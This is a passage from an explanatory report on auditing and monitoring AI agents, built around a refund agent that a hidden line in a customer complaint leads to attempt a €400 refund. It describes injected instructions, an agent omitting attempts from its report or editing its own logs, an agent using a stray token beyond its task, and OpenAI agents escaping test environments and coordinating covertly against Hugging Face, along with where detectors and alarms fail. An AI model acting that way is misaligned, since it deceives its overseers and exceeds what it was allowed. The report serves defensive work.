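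| The number of agents in the chain | In the token | Raut's draft |
| The total that several agents may refund | In a common budget | The company's own database |
| Whether an earlier attempt succeeded | In the refund service's records | Retry identifiers, if the service accepts them |
| Whether the run has read protected data | In state that all enforcement points share | Silverlock's proposal |
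| Who may read a particular value | In labels outside the model | Research systems such as Fides and CaMeL |

A signed token's contents stay the same until it expires. If one copy of a token with a €40 limit is used to spend €40, every other copy still shows a €40 limit. The remaining budget therefore has to be stored outside the token, where each payment can update it. The token can hold the task's identifier, which an enforcement point uses to look up the budget.

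Ibrahim and Li similarly object that the contents of nested tokens can't adapt once issued. They propose keeping delegations in a graph that the authorization system consults at every request. A delegation can have conditions, such as "valid only on secure hardware", which the system evaluates at that moment. A spending limit would also need a counter updated with each refund.

A company can avoid the shared budget by dividing the money in advance. The refund agent could give each payment agent a single-use token for €20. The refund service would then only have to record which tokens it had accepted, and the total could never exceed €40. But if the customer was owed €30 for the mug and €10 for the late delivery, one agent would have €10 too little and the other €10 too much, and they could not transfer the difference without a new token.

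Like the policy system, the budget database has to fail closed. Inside Maria's company, one team can run the database and require every payment tool to use it. When agents from several companies work on one task, they have to agree on who keeps the count and whether to trust it.

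## Action logs keyed to the session

A week after Maria's task, the shop's accountant learns of an attempt to refund €400 on order 2040 and asks who made it. The answer should be in an action log, a structured record of what an agent attempted and what happened, written by components outside the model. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest afterwards what an agent did with their authority. Maria can do that only if the log separates her actions from the agent's. An investigator should be able to find out from it:

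- what the session for order 1187 did, including through sub-agents
- everything that happened on Maria's behalf that day
- which of those actions were hers and which were an agent's
- what an agent attempted and an enforcement point refused

### What an ordinary log leaves out

The refund service probably keeps a log already. For that morning it might contain:

```
10:01:40 INFO refund created user=maria order=1187 amount=40.00
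10:03:12 INFO refund created user=maria order=1102 amount=15.00
```

The agent made the €40 refund, and Maria made the €15 refund by hand for another customer, but the two lines have the same form. The €400 refund is missing because a gateway refused it before it reached the refund service. The message store and the email service have their own logs, and no common identifier links their entries to these lines. An investigator could try to match entries by time, but that becomes guesswork when a dozen agents are working for different employees.

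Companies often send all their logs to a SIEM (security information and event management) system for searching and alerts. Silverlock argues that details are missing at the source, because application code outside the enforcement path often writes the records. The records may not show whether an action was a read or a deletion, or which person the agent was acting for, and a SIEM can't fill in what is missing. *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), an Internet-Draft, describes a similar gap in OAuth systems, where logging in, obtaining a token and presenting it all produce short-lived evidence, but the decision to allow the action leaves no durable signed record.

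### A record of the refused refund

When the gateway refuses the €400 refund, it could write this record:

```
{
  "event_id": "evt-3",
  "time": "2026-10-05T10:02:17Z",
  "session_id": "session-7f3a",
  "parent_session_id": null,
  "user_id": "maria",
  "agent_id": "refund-agent",
  "recorded_by": "refund-gateway",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "operation": "refund",
  "resource_requested": "2040",
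  "resource_resolved": "shop-eu/order/2040",
  "arguments": { "amount": "400.00", "currency": "EUR" },
  "token_id": "token-5c81",
  "policy_version": "order-refund-v14",
  "decision": "deny",
  "reason": "order and amount outside session limits",
  "outcome": "not_sent",
  "correlation_id": "call-9e02"
}
```

| Field | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|
| `event_id`, `time` | Which record this is, and when the gateway made the decision |
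| `session_id` | The run of the agent that attempted the refund |
| `parent_session_id` | The run that started this one. It is empty here because Maria started the session herself |
| `user_id`, `agent_id` | Whose authority the request used, and which agent used it |
| `recorded_by` | The component that wrote the record |
| `tool`, `operation` | The tool the model chose, and whether the call would read, create, change, delete or pay |
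| `resource_requested`, `resource_resolved` | The order number in the model's proposal, and the actual order the gateway matched it to |
| `arguments` | The amount and currency. For an email, the log could hold a hash of the text instead |
| `token_id` | The token that came with the request, without the token itself |
| `policy_version` | The rules in force at that moment |
| `decision`, `reason` | What the gateway decided, and why |
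| `outcome` | What happened next. Nothing reached the refund service |
| `correlation_id` | A label shared by every record about this one call |

As in the policy check, the gateway has to take the session, user and agent from the verified token, not from text the model wrote.

Decision and outcome are separate fields because an approved refund can still fail. The refund service's record of a payment would have the same correlation identifier as the gateway's record, so an investigator could match the two. The policy version is useful only if the company keeps old versions of the policy. Otherwise, nobody can check in March whether a refusal in October was correct.

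In their IETF draft, Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum for such records: the agent, the user if there is one, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time, a correlation identifier, any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and later revocations with their causes. The list has no field for whether an allowed action succeeded. Silverlock includes the outcome and, where a service reports it, the amount of data returned. The amount can show that an agent requested one customer's record but received ten thousand, which a log of requests alone would not show.

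### Two queries

The table shows six records from the same morning. It omits some fields and puts the amount in a separate column. In this run, the refund agent handed the email to a sub-agent, which had its own session.

| `event_id` | `session_id` | `parent_session_id` | `user_id` | `agent_id` | `operation` | `resource` | `amount_eur` | `decision` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| evt-1 | session-7f3a | | maria | refund-agent | read | complaint on 1187 | | allow |
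| evt-2 | session-7f3a | | maria | refund-agent | refund | order 1187 | 40 | allow |
| evt-3 | session-7f3a | | maria | refund-agent | refund | order 2040 | 400 | deny |
| evt-4 | session-c914 | session-7f3a | maria | email-agent | send | customer on 1187 | | allow |
| evt-5 | login-20b6 | | maria | | refund | order 1102 | 15 | allow |
| evt-6 | session-58d0 | | tom | refund-agent | refund | order 1190 | 20 | allow |

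To find out what the session did, an investigator could run:

```
SELECT event_id, agent_id, operation, resource, amount_eur, decision
FROM   action_log
WHERE  session_id = 'session-7f3a'
   OR  parent_session_id = 'session-7f3a'
ORDER BY event_id;
```

The query returns `evt-1` to `evt-4`. It leaves out the refund the refund agent made for Tom, although the same agent was working for both employees. If the email agent had started another agent, the query would miss that agent's actions. The company could avoid this by putting the original session's identifier in every record.

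A query about Maria's refunds can separate her actions from the agent's:

```
SELECT agent_id, decision, COUNT(*) AS refunds, SUM(amount_eur) AS total_eur
FROM   action_log
WHERE  user_id = 'maria' AND operation = 'refund'
GROUP BY agent_id, decision;
```

| `agent_id` | `decision` | `refunds` | `total_eur` |
|---|---|---|---|
| | allow | 1 | 15 |
| refund-agent | allow | 1 | 40 |
| refund-agent | deny | 1 | 400 |

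The accountant now knows that the refund agent attempted the €400 refund while acting for Maria, and that the gateway refused it. She would also have to filter by outcome to total the money that left the shop.

Both queries depend on consistent records. If one component logged Maria as "employee 318", the second query would miss any refund that component recorded for her. Silverlock calls for every component to use the same names for operations, resources and tasks. An empty agent field shows only that no agent identified itself, because an agent using Maria's own login would appear in the log as Maria.

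### Linking an action to Maria's request

None of these records shows whether Maria wanted the €40 refund. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose linking actions to requests through four types of record:

- Interaction records contain what the user typed, what the model replied, and any approval or refusal.
- Action records describe each call at the place where it took effect.
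- Delegation records show who passed which authority to whom.
- Authorization transition records show each change in what the agent may do.

The records for one task share a trace identifier, and each refers to the record that led to it. An auditor could start from the €40 refund and follow the references back to Maria's sentence about order 1187. Starting from the €400 refund, the auditor would also reach her request and see that she never mentioned order 2040.

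Transition records show how permissions change during a run. If Maria agrees at 10:01 to let the agent read the customer's other orders, the record would contain the old permissions, the new ones, the approval that caused the change and Maria's name. An auditor can replay these records in sequence to work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

A click in the agent's own window is weak evidence of such an approval, since only the harness reports it. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires a grant from the authorization server and doesn't accept the click as authorization. The server might send a notification to Maria's phone and wait for her reply, so that it has a record of the approval that doesn't depend on the harness.

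Linking records is harder when several companies are involved. Kühlewind and Birkholz, researchers at Ericsson and Fraunhofer SIT, describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund. To link them, all three companies would have to pass along the same trace identifier and keep compatible records. The proposal is an individual draft from September 2026, and its field names are placeholders.

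### Who should write the records

At the end of Maria's task, the model's report might read, "I refunded €40 on order 1187 and emailed the customer." This would be true but would omit the attempted refund of €400. The hidden line could also tell the model to leave that attempt out. Silverlock warns that an attacker can influence both the model's actions and its report through the same text. He would use such reports only to supplement records from the components that control access.

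Those components are the identity broker, the policy system, the harness and the network filter. The refund service should write records too. Kühlewind and Birkholz want a service to record each request as it arrived, not as the agent described it.

An agent may be able to change its harness's records even though the harness is outside the model. A coding agent on a laptop often runs under the same account as its harness, so a shell command could edit or delete the log file. The harness should therefore send each record promptly to a separate system that lets it add entries but not change them. Kühlewind and Birkholz also separate the store from the agent. An agent's own records may be useful for debugging, but an outside party has little reason to accept them as proof.

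Some activity will not appear even in a well-placed log:

- A network filter's record of an encrypted payment request usually lacks the amount.
- An agent may find a route that no enforcement point covers, as the PocketOS agent did with its stray token. A gateway in front of the company's approved tools would have had nothing to record.
- A full disk or a network fault can lose records even though the controls themselves are working.

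A company can detect some of these losses. If every component numbers its records, a jump from 4,117 to 4,119 shows that one is missing. The shop can also compare its action log with the payment company's list of refunds. If a refund on the list has no matching record, something made it outside the normal route. This comparison is probably the most valuable check on the log, because the list comes from a system the agent doesn't control.

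It depends on the payment company being honest. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude.

The employer must also decide what happens when logging fails. For refunds, the gateway could save the record on its own disk before it sends the request, and refuse the refund if the save fails. That would be excessive for delivery-date lookups, where an occasional missing record does little harm.

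### Detecting changes with a hash chain

An administrator with a motive might alter the log later. Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to be tamper-evident, which means that an auditor can detect a change. One common method is a hash chain. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing even one character produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. Each hash in the chain covers the previous hash and the new record:

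```
h1 = SHA-256(h0 + record 1)
h2 = SHA-256(h1 + record 2)
h3 = SHA-256(h2 + record 3)
h4 = SHA-256(h3 + record 4)
```

`h0` is a fixed starting value, and `+` joins two pieces of text. Suppose an administrator changes the amount in record 3 from €400 to €4. The record no longer matches `h3`. If he recalculates `h3`, `h4` no longer matches, because it was calculated from the old `h3`. Removing record 3 causes the same mismatch. An auditor who has a trustworthy copy of `h4` can therefore detect any change to the first four records.

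Without that copy, an administrator who controls the whole log can change record 3 and recalculate every later hash, leaving a consistent chain. Deleting records from the end is even easier. If he removes records 3 and 4, the first two still form a valid chain, and nothing in them shows that later records existed.

The company therefore needs to anchor the chain by regularly sending the latest hash and the number of records to somebody outside the administrators' control, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. With an anchor every five minutes, the refusal at 10:02:17 is unprotected until 10:05. A digital signature on each hash would stop anyone without the signing key from rewriting the chain, but not from deleting its end, because the remaining signatures would still be valid.

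Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a stronger form of anchoring called a transparency log. A separate service adds each record, or a hash of it, to a list that can only grow, and returns a signed receipt. The service must also show every auditor the same list, so the shop couldn't show one history to its bank and another to a court. Since the service might be compromised, companies with more at stake could register their records with several services.

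A chain protects records only after they are written. If a faulty gateway records €400 as €4, the chain will preserve the error. It also can't reveal a refund that no component logged. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose letting a record include evidence of which software produced it and how that software was configured. This would help expose a tampered gateway, but it wouldn't rule out bugs in approved software.

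### Common formats and their status

If every supplier used different field names, the query for Maria's refunds would have to be rewritten for each one. Two open projects offer common formats.

Software teams mainly use OpenTelemetry to find slow or failing steps in a system. It records each operation as a span, with a start, an end and a set of properties, and all the spans from one request share a trace identifier. Its conventions for generative AI, which specify how to describe a call to a model, an agent or a tool, are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a saved search for the old name would miss newer records. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June. On 21 August, they were still marked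 "Development" and had no official release there.

Many OpenTelemetry installations keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A 1% sample is fine for measuring delays, but it would probably omit the €400 refund. A company that uses OpenTelemetry for auditing therefore has to turn sampling off for these records. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that current methods of passing trace identifiers between services need extensions for identity, delegation and the state of the agent's permissions.

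Security teams designed the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) so they could search events from different products together. According to AWS, version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added AI fields for the model, token usage and conversation roles. These fields are useful, but they don't establish whose authority the agent was using.

OCSF's vocabulary can also mislead. OCSF already had an object called "Agent", which means monitoring or backup software installed on a computer, according to lmodel, an independent rendering of the schema. A search for agents could therefore return an antivirus program. OWASP, a foundation that publishes software-security guidance, maps agent tool calls onto OCSF in its own way, and its basic example puts the AI agent in the user field. A search for Maria would miss that record unless the company added her name elsewhere.

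The large cloud providers have started to add agents to their security formats. Google Cloud's description of an AI entity includes a session identifier and the entity's owners. Google Cloud suggests that an agent investigating a security alert might use the alert's identifier for the session. Two runs on the same alert would then share an identifier, so a company that wants to separate runs would need to generate a new one each time. Microsoft documents version 0.1.0 of an agent event schema for Sentinel, its SIEM. The schema doesn't prescribe a list of operations because agents can do so many different things. As a result, one product may record "refund" where another records "create payment".

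GitHub's log fields provide most of what Maria's employer needs. *Audit log events for agents* describes an enterprise log in which `actor_is_agent` marks an agent's actions, `agent_session_id` identifies the session and `user` names the person who initiated the event. An administrator can search 180 days of agent activity. None of these fields, however, shows which policy allowed an action.

According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each commit by the company's cloud-based agent lists the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. The commit message links to the session's logs, where a reviewer can find out why the agent made a change.

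GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a stream of prompts, responses and tool calls that GitHub began offering large customers in July. The stream covers agents in code editors, on the command line and in the cloud. Cantina's *Who was the agent acting on behalf of* notes that the audit log omits prompts sent from a developer's own machine, a gap the stream fills. The documented fields of a streamed record include the user and a request identifier but not `agent_session_id`, so matching the stream to the audit log may take extra work. GitHub also cuts the text to keep each record within 1 MB, which could remove the passage an investigator needs.

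### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires the provider, normally the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system.

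The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules, including these duties, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

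An agent that refunds online orders is probably not high-risk, since customer refunds are not among the listed uses. If the shop used an agent to rank job applicants, the duties would apply, and the shop would need to check how long each supplier keeps logs. Six months is at least 181 days, so a 180-day history like GitHub's would be slightly too short unless the shop exported the records.

The Act specifies which fields a log must contain only for some biometric systems. A company might therefore comply with Article 12 and still be unable to tell Maria's actions from her agent's.

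### How much of the prompt to keep

The record of the refused refund shows what the agent attempted but not why. An investigator can find the hidden line only by reading the customer's message, which was part of the model's input. This is the best reason to log every prompt and response in full. Full logs also help when an agent causes harm through a permitted action, such as sending an email that promises free replacements.

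Logs of full model inputs can be large, because the harness usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Suppose a session has 20 steps, starts with 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) and adds 2,000 tokens between steps. Its inputs total 580,000 tokens, and all but 48,000 of them are repeated from earlier steps. At about four bytes per token, 10,000 such sessions a day would produce 23 GB of logs, or about 2 GB if the harness stored each piece of text once. Action records would take only 0.2 GB, at 20 records of 1 KB per session. Storage is cheap, but many log-search services charge by volume.

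Privacy is a bigger problem than cost. A complaint might mention an illness or include a home address, and a full log would copy those details into a system that security staff and outside suppliers can search. The log would also record Maria's working day in detail, which her employer could use to monitor her. It might also contain working credentials. The thieves in the Drift breach searched customer records for passwords and keys, and a store of complete prompts would be just as attractive to thieves. Software can remove text that looks like a key before saving the log, but it will miss some keys.

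The two open proposals and OpenTelemetry tend to keep less text in the log. Silverlock writes that a useful log doesn't have to capture all prompts and responses. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* leaves out message contents unless a company chooses to include them. Kühlewind and Birkholz would put only a hash of the text in the shared record and hold the text elsewhere under tighter control. The company can then delete the text when its retention period ends without breaking the hash chain, which covers only the hash.

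Hashing protects long messages better than short values. If the log contained a plain hash of a refund amount, anyone could hash all 50,000 amounts from €0.01 to €500 and find the match. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key, prevents this.

A log can reveal a lot even if it contains no text. If Maria's agent passes the same trace identifier to a courier, a payment company and an email supplier, the three companies can combine their records of her customer. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier, or encrypting the shared one so that only an auditor can read it.

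Maria's employer could reasonably keep the action records for a year and the full text for perhaps 30 days, encrypted and open only to investigators. The action record could include the customer message's identifier and a keyed hash of its text. An investigator could use the identifier to retrieve the message from the shop's own store and the hash to confirm that it is the one the agent read. When an enforcement point refuses a call, the system could keep that session's text for longer. An attack that used only permitted actions would not trigger this, so the text that caused it might be gone if nobody noticed the attack within 30 days.

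## Detecting misuse and stopping a session

In Maria's session, a gateway refused the €400 refund on order 2040. If a broader policy had allowed it, the log would show one more refund below Maria's €500 limit, from an agent that makes refunds all day. Somebody would have to notice that the refund was wrong, work out why it happened and stop the session before the agent did anything else.

### Four causes of the same log entry

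At least four different events could have produced that entry, and each calls for a different response:

| Cause | What happened | What the records show | What to stop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | A thief copied the session's token and called the refund service himself | The refund service recorded a payment, but the harness recorded no matching tool call | The credential |
| Injected instruction | The model followed the hidden line | The harness recorded the call. Order 2040 appears in the customer's message but not in Maria's request | The session, and any other session that read the message |
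| Agent exceeding its task | The model decided by itself that a second refund would help | The harness recorded the call, and nothing the agent read contains an instruction to make it | The session, then the permission that allowed the call |
| User directing harm | Maria asked for the refund because order 2040 belongs to a friend | Her own request mentions order 2040, and her other sessions may show similar refunds | Maria's use of the agent |

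The signals can mislead. A thief who controls the harness's machine can send the request through the harness, which then records a normal tool call. Maria could also ask her friend to put the hidden line in a complaint, so that a deliberate theft looks like an injection. An investigator would have to look at her earlier sessions to suspect that the theft was deliberate.

Telling whether an agent followed an injected instruction or made its own mistake requires the text it read, but an action record may hold only a hash of that text. Recognising that an agent exceeded its task also requires a record of what it was allowed to do. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey comparing 16 approaches to agent logging, found that most record operations well but fewer record permissions, and it describes three that do.

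### Why alarms tuned to people fail

Alarms on staff accounts usually detect behaviour that is unusual for a person, such as opening hundreds of records in a minute, working at three in the morning or being active in several places at once. An agent may do all of these during normal operation.

Counting refunds per session detects misuse much better than raising the alarm threshold for the whole account, because a session for one complaint should rarely make more than one refund. Suppose an alarm goes off when an account makes more than 30 refunds an hour. The shop then runs 20 agent sessions at a time, each taking three minutes to settle one complaint with a refund, so the normal rate is 400 refunds an hour. If the shop raises the threshold to 500, a thief can add almost 100 refunds an hour without triggering the alarm. At €500 each, that is nearly €50,000 an hour.

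Some companies build a model of each employee's normal behaviour and look for departures from it. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) explains that these models take a lot of manual work because normal behaviour keeps changing, and that they still produce far more false alarms than analysts can review. An agent's behaviour can change more abruptly than an employee's, since a new model or new standing instructions may alter every session at once. The €400 refund also isn't unusual for Maria's account, so a model of normal behaviour might not flag it.

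A program's behaviour may not reveal whether it is an agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested ways of finding agents that employees run without permission, using 12 agents and 9 harmless workloads. Some of the harmless workloads were "twins" that differed from agents only in the remote service they contacted. Rules based on behaviour didn't check that service, so they could not distinguish the twins from the agents.

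### What to look for instead

The most dependable alarms are for events that should never happen when the software works, such as a token used after its session has ended, a payment with no matching tool call, or a sub-agent that no recorded session started. Even if such an event is harmless, it has probably revealed a bug. Kasselman and colleagues recommend linking events across agents, tools and services to find replayed tokens, confused deputies, attempts to gain more privilege and unexpected sequences of actions.

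The number of refused requests matters less than whether the agent is trying to reach something new each time. Agents tend to retry, so ten refusals may mean only that the model has the wrong file name. Ten refusals on ten different customers' orders are more worrying than ten on the same order.

The shop can also compare a session with the template for its task. For a refund, it might expect one complaint, one or two orders, one payment and one email. A session that opens 40 orders departs from that template even if the policy allows every read. This works best for narrow tasks, because a template for "research this market" would fit almost any activity.

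Some sequences of actions are suspicious even though each step is ordinary, such as reading many customer records and then sending a large file. The number of records alone can also be misleading. Silverlock distinguishes reading ten thousand records from modifying ten thousand, because the risks are very different.

A company can also have another model review the session. Google's Beyond Zero collects agents' prompts, plans and tool calls, which Valente and Zalewski would use to judge whether the access matches what the user intended. OpenAI monitors sequences of actions as well as individual ones. The contents of OpenAI's (2026) technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion also list plans for more chain-of-thought monitoring, in which the monitor reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Like any model that judges requests, the reviewer may be misled by the same text that misled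 the agent.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or canary, is a fake key that gives access to nothing and raises an alarm when somebody uses it. This method assumes that legitimate users have no reason to use the key. The PocketOS agent searched unrelated files for a token and might well have used a decoy if it had found one first.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys against agents that tried to export protected records from a mock service. In an exploratory run, the agent ignored every decoy. The service was leaking a genuine key, which the agent used to export the records in six calls.

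He then put the decoy where the leak had been and ran 60 sessions with a small language model, 20 under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Successful exports | Sessions in which the service cut off the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The service leaks a genuine key | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| The leak is closed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| A decoy replaces the leaked key | 0 of 20 | 19 |

Closing the leak prevented the theft. The decoy added no measurable protection, but it let the service identify and block the attacker in 19 sessions. The result comes from one mock service with one planted weakness, and the researcher told the agent where to look.

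In a later test, Ghifiardi gave a legitimate agent the correct key in its prompt, but the agent fetched the decoy, used it instead and lost its access. A decoy therefore shows that an agent used a credential it shouldn't have, but not whether the cause was a thief, a hidden instruction or the agent's own poor judgement. Ghifiardi recommends a limited, easily reversed response, such as the 15-minute block in his tests.

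*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) puts decoy credentials in the model's input and keeps the real ones in the software that runs the tools. If a decoy appears in the model's output, somebody is probably trying to extract secrets. The design doesn't cover credentials that leave in the arguments of a tool call, which is a serious gap because agents send most things through tool calls.

### What detectors have achieved in tests

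Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on complete agent sessions from two datasets. RAS-Eval covers calendars, files, databases and similar tools, while ATBench has shorter sessions and subtler attacks. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) used security logs from ordinary computers rather than agents, but it allows a comparison between language models and conventional tools on the same 75 scenarios.

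| Detector | Test data | Attacks or anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a decision-tree method (Zavrak) | RAS-Eval: 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Random forest, another tree method (Zavrak) | RAS-Eval | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| XGBoost (Zavrak) | ATBench: 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| A Llama language model (*From Noise to Signal*) | 24 normal and 51 anomalous scenarios | 45 of 51 | 2 of 24 |
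| Wazuh, a conventional security tool (*From Noise to Signal*) | The same scenarios | 16 of 51 | 1 of 24 |

Zavrak's detectors needed the content of the tool calls to work well. With only the tool's name, the length of the response and a code derived from the arguments, a detector scored 0.64 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. With the text of the arguments and responses, the same type of detector scored 0.92. A company that keeps this text out of its logs for privacy would lose much of its ability to detect attacks this way.

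Some attacks remained hard to find even with the text. One of Zavrak's detectors caught 87% of attacks that changed both a tool's input and its output, but only 37% of those that changed just the input. Replacing order 1187 with order 2040 changes only the input, and a simple rule containing the right order number would catch it every time.

The scores also depend heavily on how researchers divide their data. When the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test sessions, the detector without text scored 0.90 instead of 0.64, because it had learned to recognise the tasks. All the RAS-Eval attacks targeted a single language model, while the harmless sessions came from eight. Zavrak acknowledges that a detector might partly have learned that model's writing style.

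Other published results vary widely. Zavrak cites one detector that raised false alarms on 66.7% of harmless data. He also reports that *TraceAegis* (2025), which checks whether an agent's actions follow learned patterns, scored above 0.94 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. To use TraceAegis, however, a company would have to prepare labelled examples for each kind of task.

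Zavrak's detectors classify a session only after it ends, by which time the €400 is gone. *CatchBench* (2026) measured how early a detector can recognise that an agent's run will fail. The best method scored 0.81 after a quarter of the run and 0.82 at the end, so most of the useful evidence appeared early. But the benchmark covers failures in general, and an attacker can wait until late in a session to act.

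### Ten misused sessions in a million

A detector that looks accurate in a test may be almost useless when misuse is rare. Suppose a company runs one million sessions and ten of them involve misuse. Its detector catches all ten and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless sessions:

```
true alarms                 10
false alarms           999,990 × 0.01  ≈  10,000
share that are true         10 / 10,010  ≈  0.1%
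```

About one alarm in a thousand is real. At ten minutes each, reviewing all the alarms would take one person 1,668 hours, or most of a working year. The reviewer would probably tire of them, as people tire of constant approval requests.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are true is:

```
share = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)
```

`p` is the proportion of sessions that involve misuse, `d` is the proportion of misused sessions the detector catches, and `f` is the proportion of harmless sessions it flags. In Zavrak's XGBoost results on RAS-Eval, `d` is 0.927 and `f` is 0.071. At those rates, the company above would get about 71,000 false alarms for nine true ones.

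Test data usually hides how many of a detector's alarms would be false in real use, because it contains so many bad sessions. In one experiment in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 144 of 165 runs had failed, so at least 97% of the detector's alarms were correct. According to the paper, no real deployment fails that often, and most alarms would be false at realistic rates. If only 1% of runs failed, a detector that caught every failure but also flagged 10% of good runs would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one.

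A second check helps a great deal if it relies on different evidence. Suppose the company passes every alarm to a check that catches 90% of the misused sessions and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones:

| Stage | Misused sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that involve misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the first check | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| After the second check | 9 | 100 | 8% |

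The company now has 109 alarms, which one person could review in about 18 hours, but it has lost one real case. If both checks respond to the same thing, such as a large refund, the improvement mostly disappears. If the second check confirmed half of the first one's false alarms, 5,000 false alarms would remain. A better combination might be a model that looks for odd sequences, followed by a search for order numbers that appear in the customer's message but not in the employee's request.

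Several alarms can also be stronger evidence than one. If six sessions depart from their tasks just after reading the same attachment, the attachment is probably the cause, because harmless oddities are less likely to share a source.

An alarm must be more accurate when it triggers a more disruptive response. Pausing one session in a hundred for a quick confirmation may be acceptable, but suspending the employee each time would not be. An enforcement point that refuses refunds above €40 avoids this problem because nobody has to decide whether the request was malicious.

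### When real incidents came to light

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group that used its Claude models in a spying campaign. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, according to its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and published its findings on 13 November. Anthropic writes in the full report that its Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse of its models, identified and disrupted the campaign. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* says that Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, shared its findings with government agencies and added new classifiers to spot such abuse.

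The users directed the harm in this case, so checking whether the agent had followed their requests would not have exposed it. A model provider has an advantage in detecting such misuse because it can compare activity across accounts, whereas each target has records only of what reached its own systems.

In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, nobody had asked the agents to attack. They were OpenAI's own, taking part in internal security tests, and they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The reports give this sequence:

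| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour behind the breach emerges in OpenAI's research environment |
| Weeks before the breach | OpenAI misses warning signs, or fails to act on them |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
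| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and two outside research groups publish theirs |

The May date comes from CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, which also reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The alignment failure was that the models pursued something other than what their developers intended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the signs the company missed, which included models breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI therefore already had some of the evidence it needed when the attack began.

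Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) bases its chronology on a talk OpenAI gave in August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have its credentials revoked, and discovered that its agents were behind the attack when it learned that this had already happened.

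Each company's records showed part of the event. Hugging Face could establish what had happened on its systems, and OpenAI could link the activity to particular agents. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Hugging Face's technical account supported OpenAI's statement that the models were trying to solve a test, not to cause damage. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had studied how the agents collaborated through a secret message board. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. An alarm that judged each agent separately could have missed that coordination. The two groups' work did not cover the earlier warning signs because OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

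According to a heading in OpenAI's technical report, the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models were running with reduced safeguards. The claim was also made in hindsight, and recognising a known incident doesn't show how many false alarms the same safeguards would raise on ordinary research. Still, it suggests that the most urgent problem was the environments that monitoring didn't cover.

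Reporting took longer in a third case, in which an agent accessed a Medicare portal in June 2026 and the US government received a report only in September.

### Stopping Maria's session

Suppose an alarm goes off at 10:02:17, while Maria's agent still has an email to send. Closing the window in which the agent is running would not be enough, because its tokens would still work and its sub-agents might carry on. The employer could stop the session in this order:

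1. The harness, gateway and credential broker refuse all further calls from `session-7f3a`.
2. The authorization server revokes the session's tokens, including any refresh token, and issues no more.
3. It tells the other services that the session has ended.
4. The harness ends the agent and every sub-agent that worked for it.
5. Somebody finds out what happened to requests that the agent had already sent.
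6. The employer keeps the logs and the text the agent read, then repairs what it can.

Revoking a token at the authorization server doesn't always stop it from working. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time themselves, without contacting the server for each request. Such a service would accept Maria's token until it expired at 10:10. To prevent this, the service could check the token with the server on every request, but that adds a delay and makes every request depend on the server. Alternatively, the server could notify the service when it revokes a token.

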